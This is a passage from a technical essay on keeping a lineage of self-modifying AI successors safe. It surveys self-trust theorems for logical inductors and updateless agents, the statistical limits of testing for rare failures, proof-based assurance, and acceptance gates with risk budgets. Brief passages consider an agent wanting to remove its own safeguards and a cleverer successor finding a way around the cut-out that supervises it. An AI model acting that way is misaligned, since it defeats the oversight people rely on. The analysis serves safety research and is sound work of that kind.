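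Traders can also profit from patterns in the algorithm's mistakes about itself, and this leads to the self-trust theorem. Let $\varphi_n$ be the $n$th in a list of statements, such as "successor $n$ keeps the safety property". Let $P_n$ be the probabilities on day $n$, $\mathbb{E}_n$ the algorithm's expectations on that day, $f(n)$ some later day, and $p_n$ a threshold. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n)\big]\;\gtrsim_n\;p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n)\big].$$

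Here $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}$ is 1 if the later probability is clearly above the threshold, 0 if it isn't above it, and something in between if it is above by less than $\delta_n$. The sign $\gtrsim_n$ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but only by an amount that tends to zero as $n$ grows. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives, roughly,

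$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi\mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p.$$

The algorithm may think today that a successor is probably unsafe. If it learns that it will later consider the successor more than 95% likely to be safe, it raises its probability that the successor is safe to at least about 95%.

The gradual cutoff in $\mathrm{Ind}$ avoids self-referential paradoxes. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "on day $f(n)$, my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the algorithm should not trust its later self. A theorem with a sharp cutoff would be false because it would require this trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, describes the gradual version as giving the algorithm limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The reflection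 principle avoids the liar sentence in much the same way.

Garrabrant and colleagues also studied the probability the algorithm assigns to the consistency of its own axioms. If it works from Peano arithmetic, the probability it assigns on day $n$ that no contradiction has a proof of up to $n$ symbols approaches one as $n$ grows. The same holds for a limit of $2^n$ symbols, or any other computable function of $n$. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches one. The result for limited proofs is enough for an agent that only uses proofs of limited length.

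### A guarantee with no date

The self-trust theorem doesn't give an $\varepsilon_n$ for any particular generation. The shortfall tends to zero, but the theorem sets no day by which it must be below 1%, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm has "poor convergence bounds". They also prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes all its prices on any finite number of days. For its first million days, it could therefore give every successor a 99.9999% chance of being safe for no reason. Payor similarly noted that the guarantee only limits such distortions to a finite amount over infinite time.

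The criterion rules out only unlimited profits. If the algorithm is wrong about one successor and a trader wins a dollar from that mistake, the algorithm still satisfies the criterion. A few early mistakes don't matter when predicting digits of $\pi$, but a lineage may not survive even one mistake about a successor.

Even if someone knew how fast the shortfall shrank, it might shrink too slowly for its sum to be finite, as with the earlier schedule of $0.01/n$. The step of dividing both sides can also magnify a small shortfall. Suppose the shortfall is 0.001, and the algorithm assigns only a 1% chance that its later probability will be above 95%. Dividing by 1% turns 0.001 into 0.1, so the guarantee falls from 95% to 85%.

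The algorithm also needs feedback on whether its probabilities were right. Deduction eventually provides this for the $n$th digit of $\pi$. But the claim that a successor will never cause a catastrophe may stay unresolved as long as no catastrophe happens, and a catastrophe would disprove it only after the harm was done. The theorem is also about the same algorithm on a later day, working from the same stream of theorems, so it doesn't cover a successor that learns differently.

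One attempt to build a self-trusting agent uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions each turn by comparing their expected utilities. In the limit, the agent provably expects its own later choices to do at least as well as handing the next few turns to another program. But the proof covers only a fixed number of turns, and only rival programs simple enough for the agent to work out their actions in advance.

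It also assumes that the agent values "whatever I choose next" as highly as the specific action it will choose, even after another program has controlled the last few turns. Twenty such turns allow $2^{20}$ possible histories, more than a million, and the assumption has to hold for all of them. If the number of turns grew over time, new histories could appear faster than the agent learned to judge them. The write-up compares the agent to someone deciding whether to swim to a distant island that keeps receding. She may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but still stay on the beach because she doesn't quite trust herself to keep going at every stroke.

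The agent also gets no feedback about actions it doesn't take. This is a particular problem when it judges a rewrite of its own code, which it may never have tried.

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later decisions if it wouldn't prefer to modify them, given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT). Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing its current situation. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation, while in UDT 1.0 it chooses an action for one observation at a time.

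Three theorems each show that, under certain assumptions, the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only fairness, which means that a policy's utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. Suppose a robot considers rewiring itself with a soldering iron. By assumption, it could instead pretend to use the soldering iron and then act exactly as the rewired robot would. Fairness makes these two options equally good, so the robot gains nothing by rewiring itself. A developer who inspected robots and rewarded those with simpler wiring would violate the fairness assumption.

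Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. An agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later decision it can't foresee, but real agents can't plan everything in advance.

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it presses red, because red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. An agent like this could gain by changing itself.

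The second theorem therefore adds a coordination assumption. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. This rules out the button problem, but Demski and colleagues call it a bold and unjustifiable assumption, because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

The third theorem keeps UDT 1.0 but replaces both assumptions with five more detailed ones:

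- A self-modification changes the response to just one observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- Forcing a later action by self-modification is worth the same as choosing that action anyway.
- For any two decisions, the agent values "whatever turns out to be the best choice for the other decision" at least as highly as the specific best choice. They call this faith in joint argmax.
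- The agent expects its best choice for one decision to still be the best when it takes the other decision into account.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions it will take.

Under these assumptions, any self-modifying action $a_m$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u\mid a_m)\;\le\;\max_{a\text{ not self-modifying}}\mathbb{E}_p(u\mid a),$$

where $u$ is the agent's utility and $p$ its beliefs before it observes anything. This is closer to real trust, because the agent relies on later choices without knowing what they will be. But faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The limit on self-modification is severe too, since it leaves out a rewrite that makes the agent rewrite itself again.

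An agent that satisfies this inequality may still have a high chance of failure, because the expectations come from $p$, which Demski and colleagues describe as the agent's subjective beliefs. Suppose $u$ is 1 if there is never a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. An agent might believe it has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe whether or not it makes a certain rewrite, when the rewrite would actually cut that chance to 50%. Because the theorem allows ties, it doesn't rule out the agent making this rewrite. The theorem also doesn't require $u$ to be good, so an agent that wants a catastrophe could satisfy every assumption and have no wish to change.

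Successors can also become unsafe without any agent wanting them to. The permission-checking programs became unsafe during attempts to make them more efficient. Each $\varepsilon_n$ has to include failures like these as well as deliberate changes of goals. The theorems address only one risk, that an agent would want to remove its own safeguards.

Demski and colleagues' current results require the agent to reason about itself more perfectly than any computer could, so they hope to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The researchers suggest letting the agent act as if it had learned from later reasoning whenever that helps, but they haven't worked out how to do this. An earlier attempt with Martín Soto produced a version of updateless decision theory that they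 don't consider very good, but no tiling theorem.

### When the agent's estimates are slightly wrong

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the third theorem's strongest assumption. The note gives no author or date, though it cites a manuscript from September 2025, and it shows no sign of peer review. It allows the agent to undervalue its own unknown best choice by up to $\varepsilon$, and derives

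$$\mathbb{E}_p(u\mid a_m)\;\le\;\max_{a\text{ not self-modifying}}\mathbb{E}_p(u\mid a)+\varepsilon.$$

The error passes through unchanged because the original proof uses faith in joint argmax only once, and the later steps are exact equalities. The note then allows errors in two of those later steps, where the agent must coordinate its choices and know its own decision rule. These errors add to the first.

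This resembles the union bound, but the errors here come from different steps in an argument about a single decision, not from successive generations, and they are measured in utility. If $u$ is again 1 for no catastrophe and 0 otherwise, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means the agent thinks a self-modification could raise its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point, though it could be badly wrong about that.

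A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't make self-modification rare, either. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility will modify itself for a gain of a millionth of a point as surely as for a large one. The bound would prevent self-modification if every such change also had a drawback that the agent counted as a loss of more than $\varepsilon$.

The note goes on to argue that a learning agent's errors disappear over time, but only on average:

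$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;\to\;0.$$

This is much weaker than a finite sum. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in every other round. After a million rounds the average error is only 0.001, but a thousand errors of the largest possible size have occurred, and infinitely many more will follow.

To get this result without special assumptions about how the agent's decisions affect each other, the note requires the agent to keep exploring. The agent must try every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently, and the average reward for each combination must stay the same. The agent doesn't have to try irreversible self-modifications, because the fairness assumption lets it learn their value by imitating their effects. But it does have to try every combination of ordinary actions, so if one of those causes a catastrophe, the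 agent will eventually cause it.

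## What tests and proofs can each establish about the next successor

A developer can test the next successor or prove something about it, rather than rely on an agent's own probabilities. Tests can put an upper limit on how often the successor fails, but a long lineage needs very low limits, which take very many tests to establish.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a successor fails each trial with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through $m$ trials without a failure is

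$$(1-p)^m\approx e^{-mp}.$$

If a successor fails each independent trial with probability $p=3/m$, the chance of seeing $m$ clean trials is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%. A developer who has seen $m$ clean trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $3/m$. The 95% means that a successor with a failure rate of $3/m$ or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the chance that this particular successor's failure rate is below $3/m$, which also depends on how common bad candidates are.

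If we divide a risk budget of 0.01 among the generations in proportion to $1/n^2$, generation $n$ is allowed a failure chance of about $0.0061/n^2$, because $1+1/4+1/9+\dots$ is about 1.645.

| Generation | Allowed chance of failure | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 in 1,000 | about 490 |
| 10 | 6 in 100,000 | about 49,000 |
| 100 | 6 in 10 million | about 4.9 million |
| 1,000 | 6 in a billion | about 490 million |

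The first thousand generations together would take about 165 billion clean trials.

Even these figures assume that one trial covers everything a successor will do while it is in charge, because the allowance applies to that whole period. If a successor makes a million decisions and each trial tests only one, generation 1,000 needs about 500 trillion clean trials.

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to how rare failures must be. Wu and colleagues' betting test avoided this because its allowance limited only the chance of wrongly accepting a candidate, not the candidate's own failure rate.

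### Wrong statements need a budget too

A developer who certifies every generation at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of making a wrong statement each time, and that chance doesn't shrink from one generation to the next. If every candidate is just over its limit, the chance of making no wrong statements falls below half after 14 candidates.

To keep all the statements true with high probability, the developer needs a second series of allowances. Let $\delta_n$ be the allowed chance of wrongly certifying generation $n$. The number of clean trials is then about

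$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta_n)}{\varepsilon_n}.$$

Suppose generation 1,000 gets the same allowance for a wrong statement as for a failure, 6 in a billion. The logarithm is then about 19 instead of 3, and the number of clean trials needed rises from 490 million to about 3.1 billion. The risk to the whole lineage is at most the sum of both series, 0.02. Cutting the chance of a wrong statement from 5% to 6 in a billion takes about six times as many trials, but cutting the failure rate by the same factor would take eight million times as many.

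Adding the two series is cautious because it counts every wrong statement as a catastrophe, even though a successor whose failure rate is just above its limit will probably never fail in use. If a trial covers a whole working life, the chance that a successor passes $m$ trials and then fails in use is $p(1-p)^m$. This is at most about $1/(2.7m)$, which it reaches when $p$ is about $1/m$. So 60 million clean trials keep the chance to about 6 in a billion at most, whatever $p$ is. A developer who cares only about survival can use the 60 million figure, with an allowance for every candidate tested, instead of the 3.1 billion needed for every stated limit to be true as well.

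### The case against testing for very rare failures

Aviation engineers faced similar numbers decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although it formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that exempting software made no sense, then asked whether anyone could show that a program met such a standard.

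They supposed that a program had run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and that the observer began with no idea of its failure rate. The chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run without failure for some time has even odds of running that long again. To have even odds of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. An observer can start with a more favourable belief about the program, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that belief. For example, someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds of the program lasting a million has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

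Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If the system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. This exception may not cover an AI that makes only a few dangerous decisions, because testers also have to judge whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program.

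Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that often cause failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely do. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures and fixes, and 70 times after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a careful developer has to restart the count of clean trials after each fix.

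Voting among several moderately reliable programs, like voting among Christiano's copies, relies on their failures being independent. Butler and Finelli (1991) showed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests can't confirm independence at the level needed. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If two actually fail together once in ten million hours, hundreds of times more often, a century of testing will probably still reveal no joint failure. Experiments can refute independence, as one with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs did, but they can't establish it for very reliable software.

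A good record over earlier generations doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Again starting from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini gave a development method that has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ a chance of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding next time. In a lineage, the next generation would then have a failure chance of $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ safe ones. These chances shrink, but their sum is infinite. A lineage that has survived a thousand generations has only about even odds of surviving the next thousand. Littlewood and Strigini thought their formula was probably too optimistic because it treats every product as equally similar to the ones before, an assumption that is especially generous when successors are more capable than their predecessors.

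Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered their basic message valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged the answers was right. They also wrote that the limit on the reliability people can demonstrate depends on the system, which could be a few lines of code or an air traffic control network, and on how much evidence people can collect about it. It is not fixed at about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, as their work was commonly read to mean. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate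 ultra-high reliability.

### When the conditions change

When Steinhardt proposed martingales in a 2013 forum discussion, a sceptic asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. He argued that tests could provide them only if the trials were independent draws from one fixed distribution, because otherwise every change of context would break the guarantee. Someone replied that some statistical tests don't make this assumption.

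The reply is correct. Let $p_i$ be the chance of failure in trial $i$, given everything that happened in earlier trials. The $p_i$ can differ and can depend on the past in any way. The chance of a clean run in which the $p_i$ add up to 3 or more is at most 5%, by the same reasoning as for the gambler's winnings. So after $m$ clean trials, the developer can still state with 95% confidence that the *average* failure chance was below $3/m$.

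But this is an average over the conditions that came up during testing, and the sceptic was worried about later ones. The permission-checking programs failed when Zhang and colleagues added a new rule, and half a billion more clean trials under the old rules would not have revealed the problem.

A developer can allow for a limited difference between testing and use by running more trials. If no situation will be more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, so ten times as many trials without a failure are enough to support the same bound. No number of trials is enough for a situation that never came up in testing. A lineage is likely to meet such situations, because a more capable successor can get into circumstances that its predecessors could not.

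Adding the new situations to the tests helps, but Zhou and colleagues point out that once evaluators extend a set of tests, earlier scores no longer measure the same thing. They recommend testing earlier generations again, or comparing all generations on a fixed part of the set. For rare failures, a developer would need many clean trials in the new situations too. With physical robots, each trial takes time, and a failed one may do irreversible harm.

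### What can be wrong with a proof

A proof can cover every situation in its model at once, including ones that no test would ever reach, so the number of trials no longer matters. But the developer then has to ask how likely the proof is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this question for scientific reports on catastrophic risks, such as the safety reports on particle colliders. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

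$$\Pr(X)=\Pr(X\mid A)\Pr(A)+\Pr(X\mid \text{not }A)\Pr(\text{not }A).$$

A report gives only $\Pr(X\mid A)$, the probability of failure ($X$) given that the report's argument is sound ($A$). Suppose a proof shows that a successor can never fail, so that this probability is zero. If there is a 0.001 chance that the proof is flawed, and the successor would fail with probability 0.1 in that case, the overall risk is $0.001\times0.1=0.0001$. This exceeds the earlier schedule's limit for every generation from the eighth onwards, and is about 16,000 times the limit for generation 1,000.

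If an argument that puts the risk at or near zero has a flaw, the true risk could be higher but hardly any lower. With an estimate of 30%, a flaw could mean that the true risk is higher or lower.

Both numbers in the example are illustrative. For comparison, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. These figures are weak evidence about computer-checked proofs, which should contain far fewer errors. Better evidence would be a record of how often a "proved" property of software turns out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was keeping one.

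Several things can be wrong even if every step of the proof follows from the last:

- The specification may leave out something that matters. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The aircraft had put the "healthiest" of its two fuel computers in charge, but that computer couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate system detected the low fuel, but the aircraft ignored its warning unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace the incident to a mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy, which was a fault in the requirements.
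- The model of the world may be wrong. A proof is about a formal description of the successor and its surroundings, and no proof can show that the description matches reality.
- The proof checker is itself a program and may have a bug. A mistake in a widely used search routine for the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.
- The hardware may not do what the proof assumes. In the 1990s, Intel sold several million Pentium processors that got some divisions wrong.

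Only the risks that are new in each generation add up over a lineage. A wrong specification or faulty checker that never changes is a single shared flaw, like false axioms, so its 0.0001 probability counts once. If every generation needs a new argument with its own 0.0001 chance of a flaw, a hundred generations use up the whole risk budget of 0.01. The model of the world is probably the hardest part to keep fixed, since successors with new abilities act in new surroundings.

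Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 0.001 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls to one in ten million. That is still about 16 times too high for generation 1,000. Two proofs from the same specification would also share any mistake in it.

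### Software that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby call software perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. This claim suits long-running systems better than a low failure rate does. It is also stronger than correctness against a specification, because the specification may be wrong. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but a simple one with a good proof and no failures in testing may have a high probability of being perfect.

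Suppose that probability is 0.99, and that an imperfect version would fail on each use with probability $f$. The chance that the program survives $t$ uses is

$$0.99+0.01\,(1-f)^t,$$

which never falls below 0.99. To see how much this helps, let $f$ be 1 in 1,000, and compare the program with another that is known to fail once in a million uses. On the first use, the possibly perfect program is ten times more likely to fail, at 1 in 100,000. Over ten million uses, it has a 99% chance of surviving, while the other program has a chance of about 0.005%.

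Tests and proofs complement each other. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a program is imperfect. If an imperfect program would fail once in a thousand uses, 10,000 clean trials reduce that chance to less than one in a million. If it would fail only once in a billion uses, the same trials leave the chance almost unchanged. A relatively small number of trials can therefore rule out flaws that cause frequent failures, but confidence that there are no rare ones has to come mostly from the proof and the simplicity of the program.

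Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 would be believable for suitable software, though they admit that people have no experience of assessing such numbers. A large neural network is far from the simple programs they had in mind. Their own example was the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which has a complicated software system and a much simpler hard-wired one. Either can shut the reactor down. If the simple system is perfect, the pair never fails. If it isn't, they assume that it fails whenever the software does. So

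$$\Pr(\text{both fail when needed})\le\Pr(\text{software fails})\times\Pr(\text{simple system is imperfect}).$$

Multiplying 1 in 1,000 for the software by 1 in 100 for the simple system gives 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add another 1 in 100,000 for faults common to both, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs.

A developer could use the same arrangement for a lineage, with a capable successor in place of the software and a simple cut-out to stop it. Faults common to both would then limit the arrangement's safety, however good the cut-out was. British assessors are often unwilling to accept a figure below 1 in 100,000 for doubts about such faults. If each generation brought a new doubt of that size, a total risk budget of 0.01 would last a thousand generations.

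### Whether successors inherit perfection

The 99% floor applies to one program. It carries over to a lineage only if a perfect program's successors are perfect too. Let $\eta_n$ be the chance that generation $n$ is imperfect, given that all earlier generations were perfect. If the starting agent is perfect with probability 0.99, then

$$\Pr(\text{no generation ever fails})\;\ge\;0.99\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\eta_n).$$

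If every $\eta_n$ is zero, the floor stays at 99% forever. If each successor is a new design with its own 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound eventually falls to zero. The sum of the $\eta_n$ must therefore be small and finite, as with the $\varepsilon_n$. The developer still benefits because the number of decisions each generation makes no longer matters.

Copying the safety-critical part unchanged may not pass its perfection on to the next generation. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. An AI is part of the operating environment of the cut-out that supervises it, so a cut-out that was perfect for one generation may fail against a cleverer successor that finds a way around it.

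One can also infer a new system's chance of perfection from the record of similar earlier systems, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues do in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. The inference depends on how similar the systems are, and Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody had a convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

A developer could instead call a program perfect only if it never fails and accepts only perfect successors, which is how the chocolate problem defines a winner. If the starting agent has a 99% chance of being perfect in this sense, there is also a 99% chance that the whole lineage is perfect. But the 99% is now much harder to justify, because the proof has to cover everything the agent might accept, which brings back the Löbian obstacle and the constructions for avoiding it. Testing helps little in showing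 that an agent accepts only perfect successors, since tests can try only a few of the programs it might accept.

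## Whether a lineage with a fixed risk budget can keep improving

A gate that rejects every successor never accepts an unsafe one, but it also stops the lineage from improving. A risk budget is useful only if the gate can stay within it and still accept good successors. These aims conflict because a gate usually lowers its false-acceptance rate by becoming stricter, and a stricter gate also rejects more safe proposals. A single-author preprint by Scrivens tries to show how severe the conflict is.

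### Two sums

For the $n$th proposal, let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens wants a gate with

$$\sum_n\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_n\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite. The second means that if every proposal were safe, the expected number of acceptances would be infinite. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but not the second.

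Scrivens considers gates that reduce each proposal to a few measured features and decide from those alone. The features of safe and unsafe proposals overlap, meaning that any set of features that has a positive chance of appearing in a safe proposal can also appear in an unsafe one. Let the likelihood ratio $\ell(x)$ be how many times more common the features $x$ are among safe proposals than among unsafe ones. If $\ell$ never exceeded 10, then $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ could be at most $10\,\delta_n$, so the sum of $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ would be finite whenever the sum of $\delta_n$ was.

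Usually $\ell$ has no upper limit, but its very large values may be rare. Let $P^-$ be the distribution of features among unsafe proposals and $A_n$ the set of features that the gate accepts. A standard result called Hölder's inequality gives, for any $\alpha>1$,

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n=\int_{A_n}\ell\,dP^-\;\le\;\Big(\int \ell^{\alpha}\,dP^-\Big)^{1/\alpha}\,P^-(A_n)^{1-1/\alpha}.$$

The first factor is a constant, $C$, and $P^-(A_n)$ is just $\delta_n$. Writing $\beta$ for $1-1/\alpha$, we get

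$$\mathrm{TPR}_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}.$$

If $\delta_n$ falls like $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, then $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is at most a constant times $1/n^{p\beta}$. The sum of this bound over all $n$ is finite if $p\beta>1$, and Scrivens assumes that large values of $\ell$ are rare enough to allow such a $\beta$. The expected number of safe proposals that the gate accepts is then finite, even if the lineage never ends.

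The total number of safe proposals the gate accepts can be very small. Suppose the gate gives each proposal a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe proposals follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The bound then holds with $\beta=2/3$ and $C\approx2.7$. If a developer divides a risk budget of 0.01 in proportion to $1/n^2$, the gate accepts at most about 0.33 safe proposals in total on average, so most such lineages would never install a safe successor.

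The theorem doesn't cover every summable schedule. One exception is $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, which has a finite sum but falls more slowly than $1/n^p$ for any $p$ above 1. Scrivens concedes that the best gate may meet both conditions on a schedule like this. It does with the bell curves, because $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ exceeds $\delta_n$ by a factor that grows faster than any power of $\ln n$. That factor eventually outgrows $\ln^2 n$, so $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ ends up above $1/n$, whose sum is infinite. A finite risk budget therefore doesn't by itself rule out endless acceptances.

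### A million proposals

Scrivens also gives a limit for a finite number of proposals, which applies to every schedule. As a gate becomes more lenient, each further increase in $\delta$ gains fewer additional safe proposals. The best way to divide a budget $B$ among $N$ proposals is therefore evenly, and the expected number of acceptances, if all the proposals are safe, is at most

$$N\times\mathrm{TPR}(B/N).$$

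If safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, $\mathrm{TPR}(\delta)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+\Delta)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\Delta=1$, a budget of 1 and a million proposals, the gate may accept only one unsafe proposal in a million, so its cutoff must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe score, and only about 87 safe proposals in a million reach it.

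A budget of 1 guarantees nothing, because it only limits the chance of failure to 100%. With a budget of 0.01, the cutoff is 4.61 standard deviations above the average safe score, and the gate accepts about 2 safe proposals in a million. A billion proposals with the same budget would raise the cutoff only to about 6 standard deviations.

The separation matters even more than the budget:

| Separation | Chance that a safe proposal outscores an unsafe one | Accepted per million, budget 1 | Accepted per million, budget 0.01 |
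|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 52.5% | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 76% | 87 | 2 |
| 3 | 98% | about 40,000 | about 4,500 |
| 5 | 99.98% | about 597,000 | about 270,000 |

Scrivens cites measurements of three physical systems in which the separation was between 0.059 and 0.091. At a separation of 0.09, the gate does little better than one that ignores the features and accepts one proposal in a million at random, but at 5, a small risk budget is hardly an obstacle to improvement. So we can't conclude from the formula that improvement is impossible without measuring how well the gate can tell safe successors from unsafe ones.

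The $\delta_n$ also exceed the actual risk unless every proposal is unsafe. If only 2% of proposals are unsafe, the $\delta_n$ can add up to 0.5 and still stay within a risk budget of 0.01. With a separation of 1, the gate then accepts about 49 safe proposals instead of 2.

### A ball of safe changes

Scrivens proposes to escape this limit with a gate based on proof. The method starts with a system whose parameters, $\theta_0$, someone has verified as safe with some margin, such as a robot's smallest distance from any obstacle. It also needs a proven Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the robot's path can change per unit of change in the parameters. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a radius, and every system whose parameters are within that radius of $\theta_0$ is safe in the scenarios that the proof covers. A gate that accepts exactly the systems in this ball has $\delta_n=0$.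 If proposals keep landing in the ball with a fixed positive probability, the gate accepts infinitely many. Scrivens compares the 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a gate of this kind that accepts half of 1,000,000 proposals.

But the number of acceptances is a poor measure of improvement. Eighty-seven successors that each doubled the lineage's abilities would improve it far more than 500,000 that changed almost nothing. The ball also stays centred on $\theta_0$. If the ball has radius $r$ and a system's performance can change by at most $k$ per unit of distance, no accepted successor can be more than $kr$ better than the original, even if the lineage goes on accepting changes forever.

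The ball may also be very small. Using the constants Scrivens derives for language models, a model the size of OpenAI's early GPT-2 can take about 3.5 training steps before it leaves the ball, and a model with seven billion parameters can take about 2.3. To go further, the developer has to verify a new centre and draw a new ball around it. If each new proof has its own chance of a flaw, these chances again have to fit within a risk budget.

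The comparison is also unfair because the other gates use only a few features, while the verifier uses all the parameters to compute their distance from $\theta_0$. That distance is a single number, so a feature-based gate could use it too. Every proposal at a small enough distance is safe, so safe and unsafe proposals don't overlap there and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. The verifier's advantage comes from a proof that a region contains nothing unsafe, which any kind of gate could use.

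Scrivens tested the ball on GPT-2 by varying 147,456 LoRA parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe. The estimated acceptance rate for safe changes was 0.352.

This is weak evidence for the method. Fifty clean trials only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of changes in the ball are unsafe. A model can also keep a low perplexity and still be dangerous. And because the changes were random, the test didn't measure improvement.

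The Lipschitz constant was also an estimate. Scrivens measured how perplexity responded to sampled changes and multiplied the result by five, which gave 0.168. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by this constant gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. Within the smaller ball, changes in perplexity used at most 0.05 of the margin, so the test did not come close to the limit the constant was meant to establish. The eight unsafe changes were all more than 3.8 from $\theta_0$. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimated constant was too low, and the uncapped ball would have included an unsafe model.

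For networks with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates the constants instead of estimating them. In one test of a 240-parameter controller, all 200 changes inside the ball were safe, and the acceptance rate was 0.286.

### When proposals become safer

The share of unsafe proposals may also change as the lineage develops. Let $u_n$ be the chance that proposal $n$ is unsafe, given that the lineage has been safe so far. The total risk is then at most $\sum u_n\delta_n$, so if $u_n$ falls, $\delta_n$ doesn't have to fall as fast.

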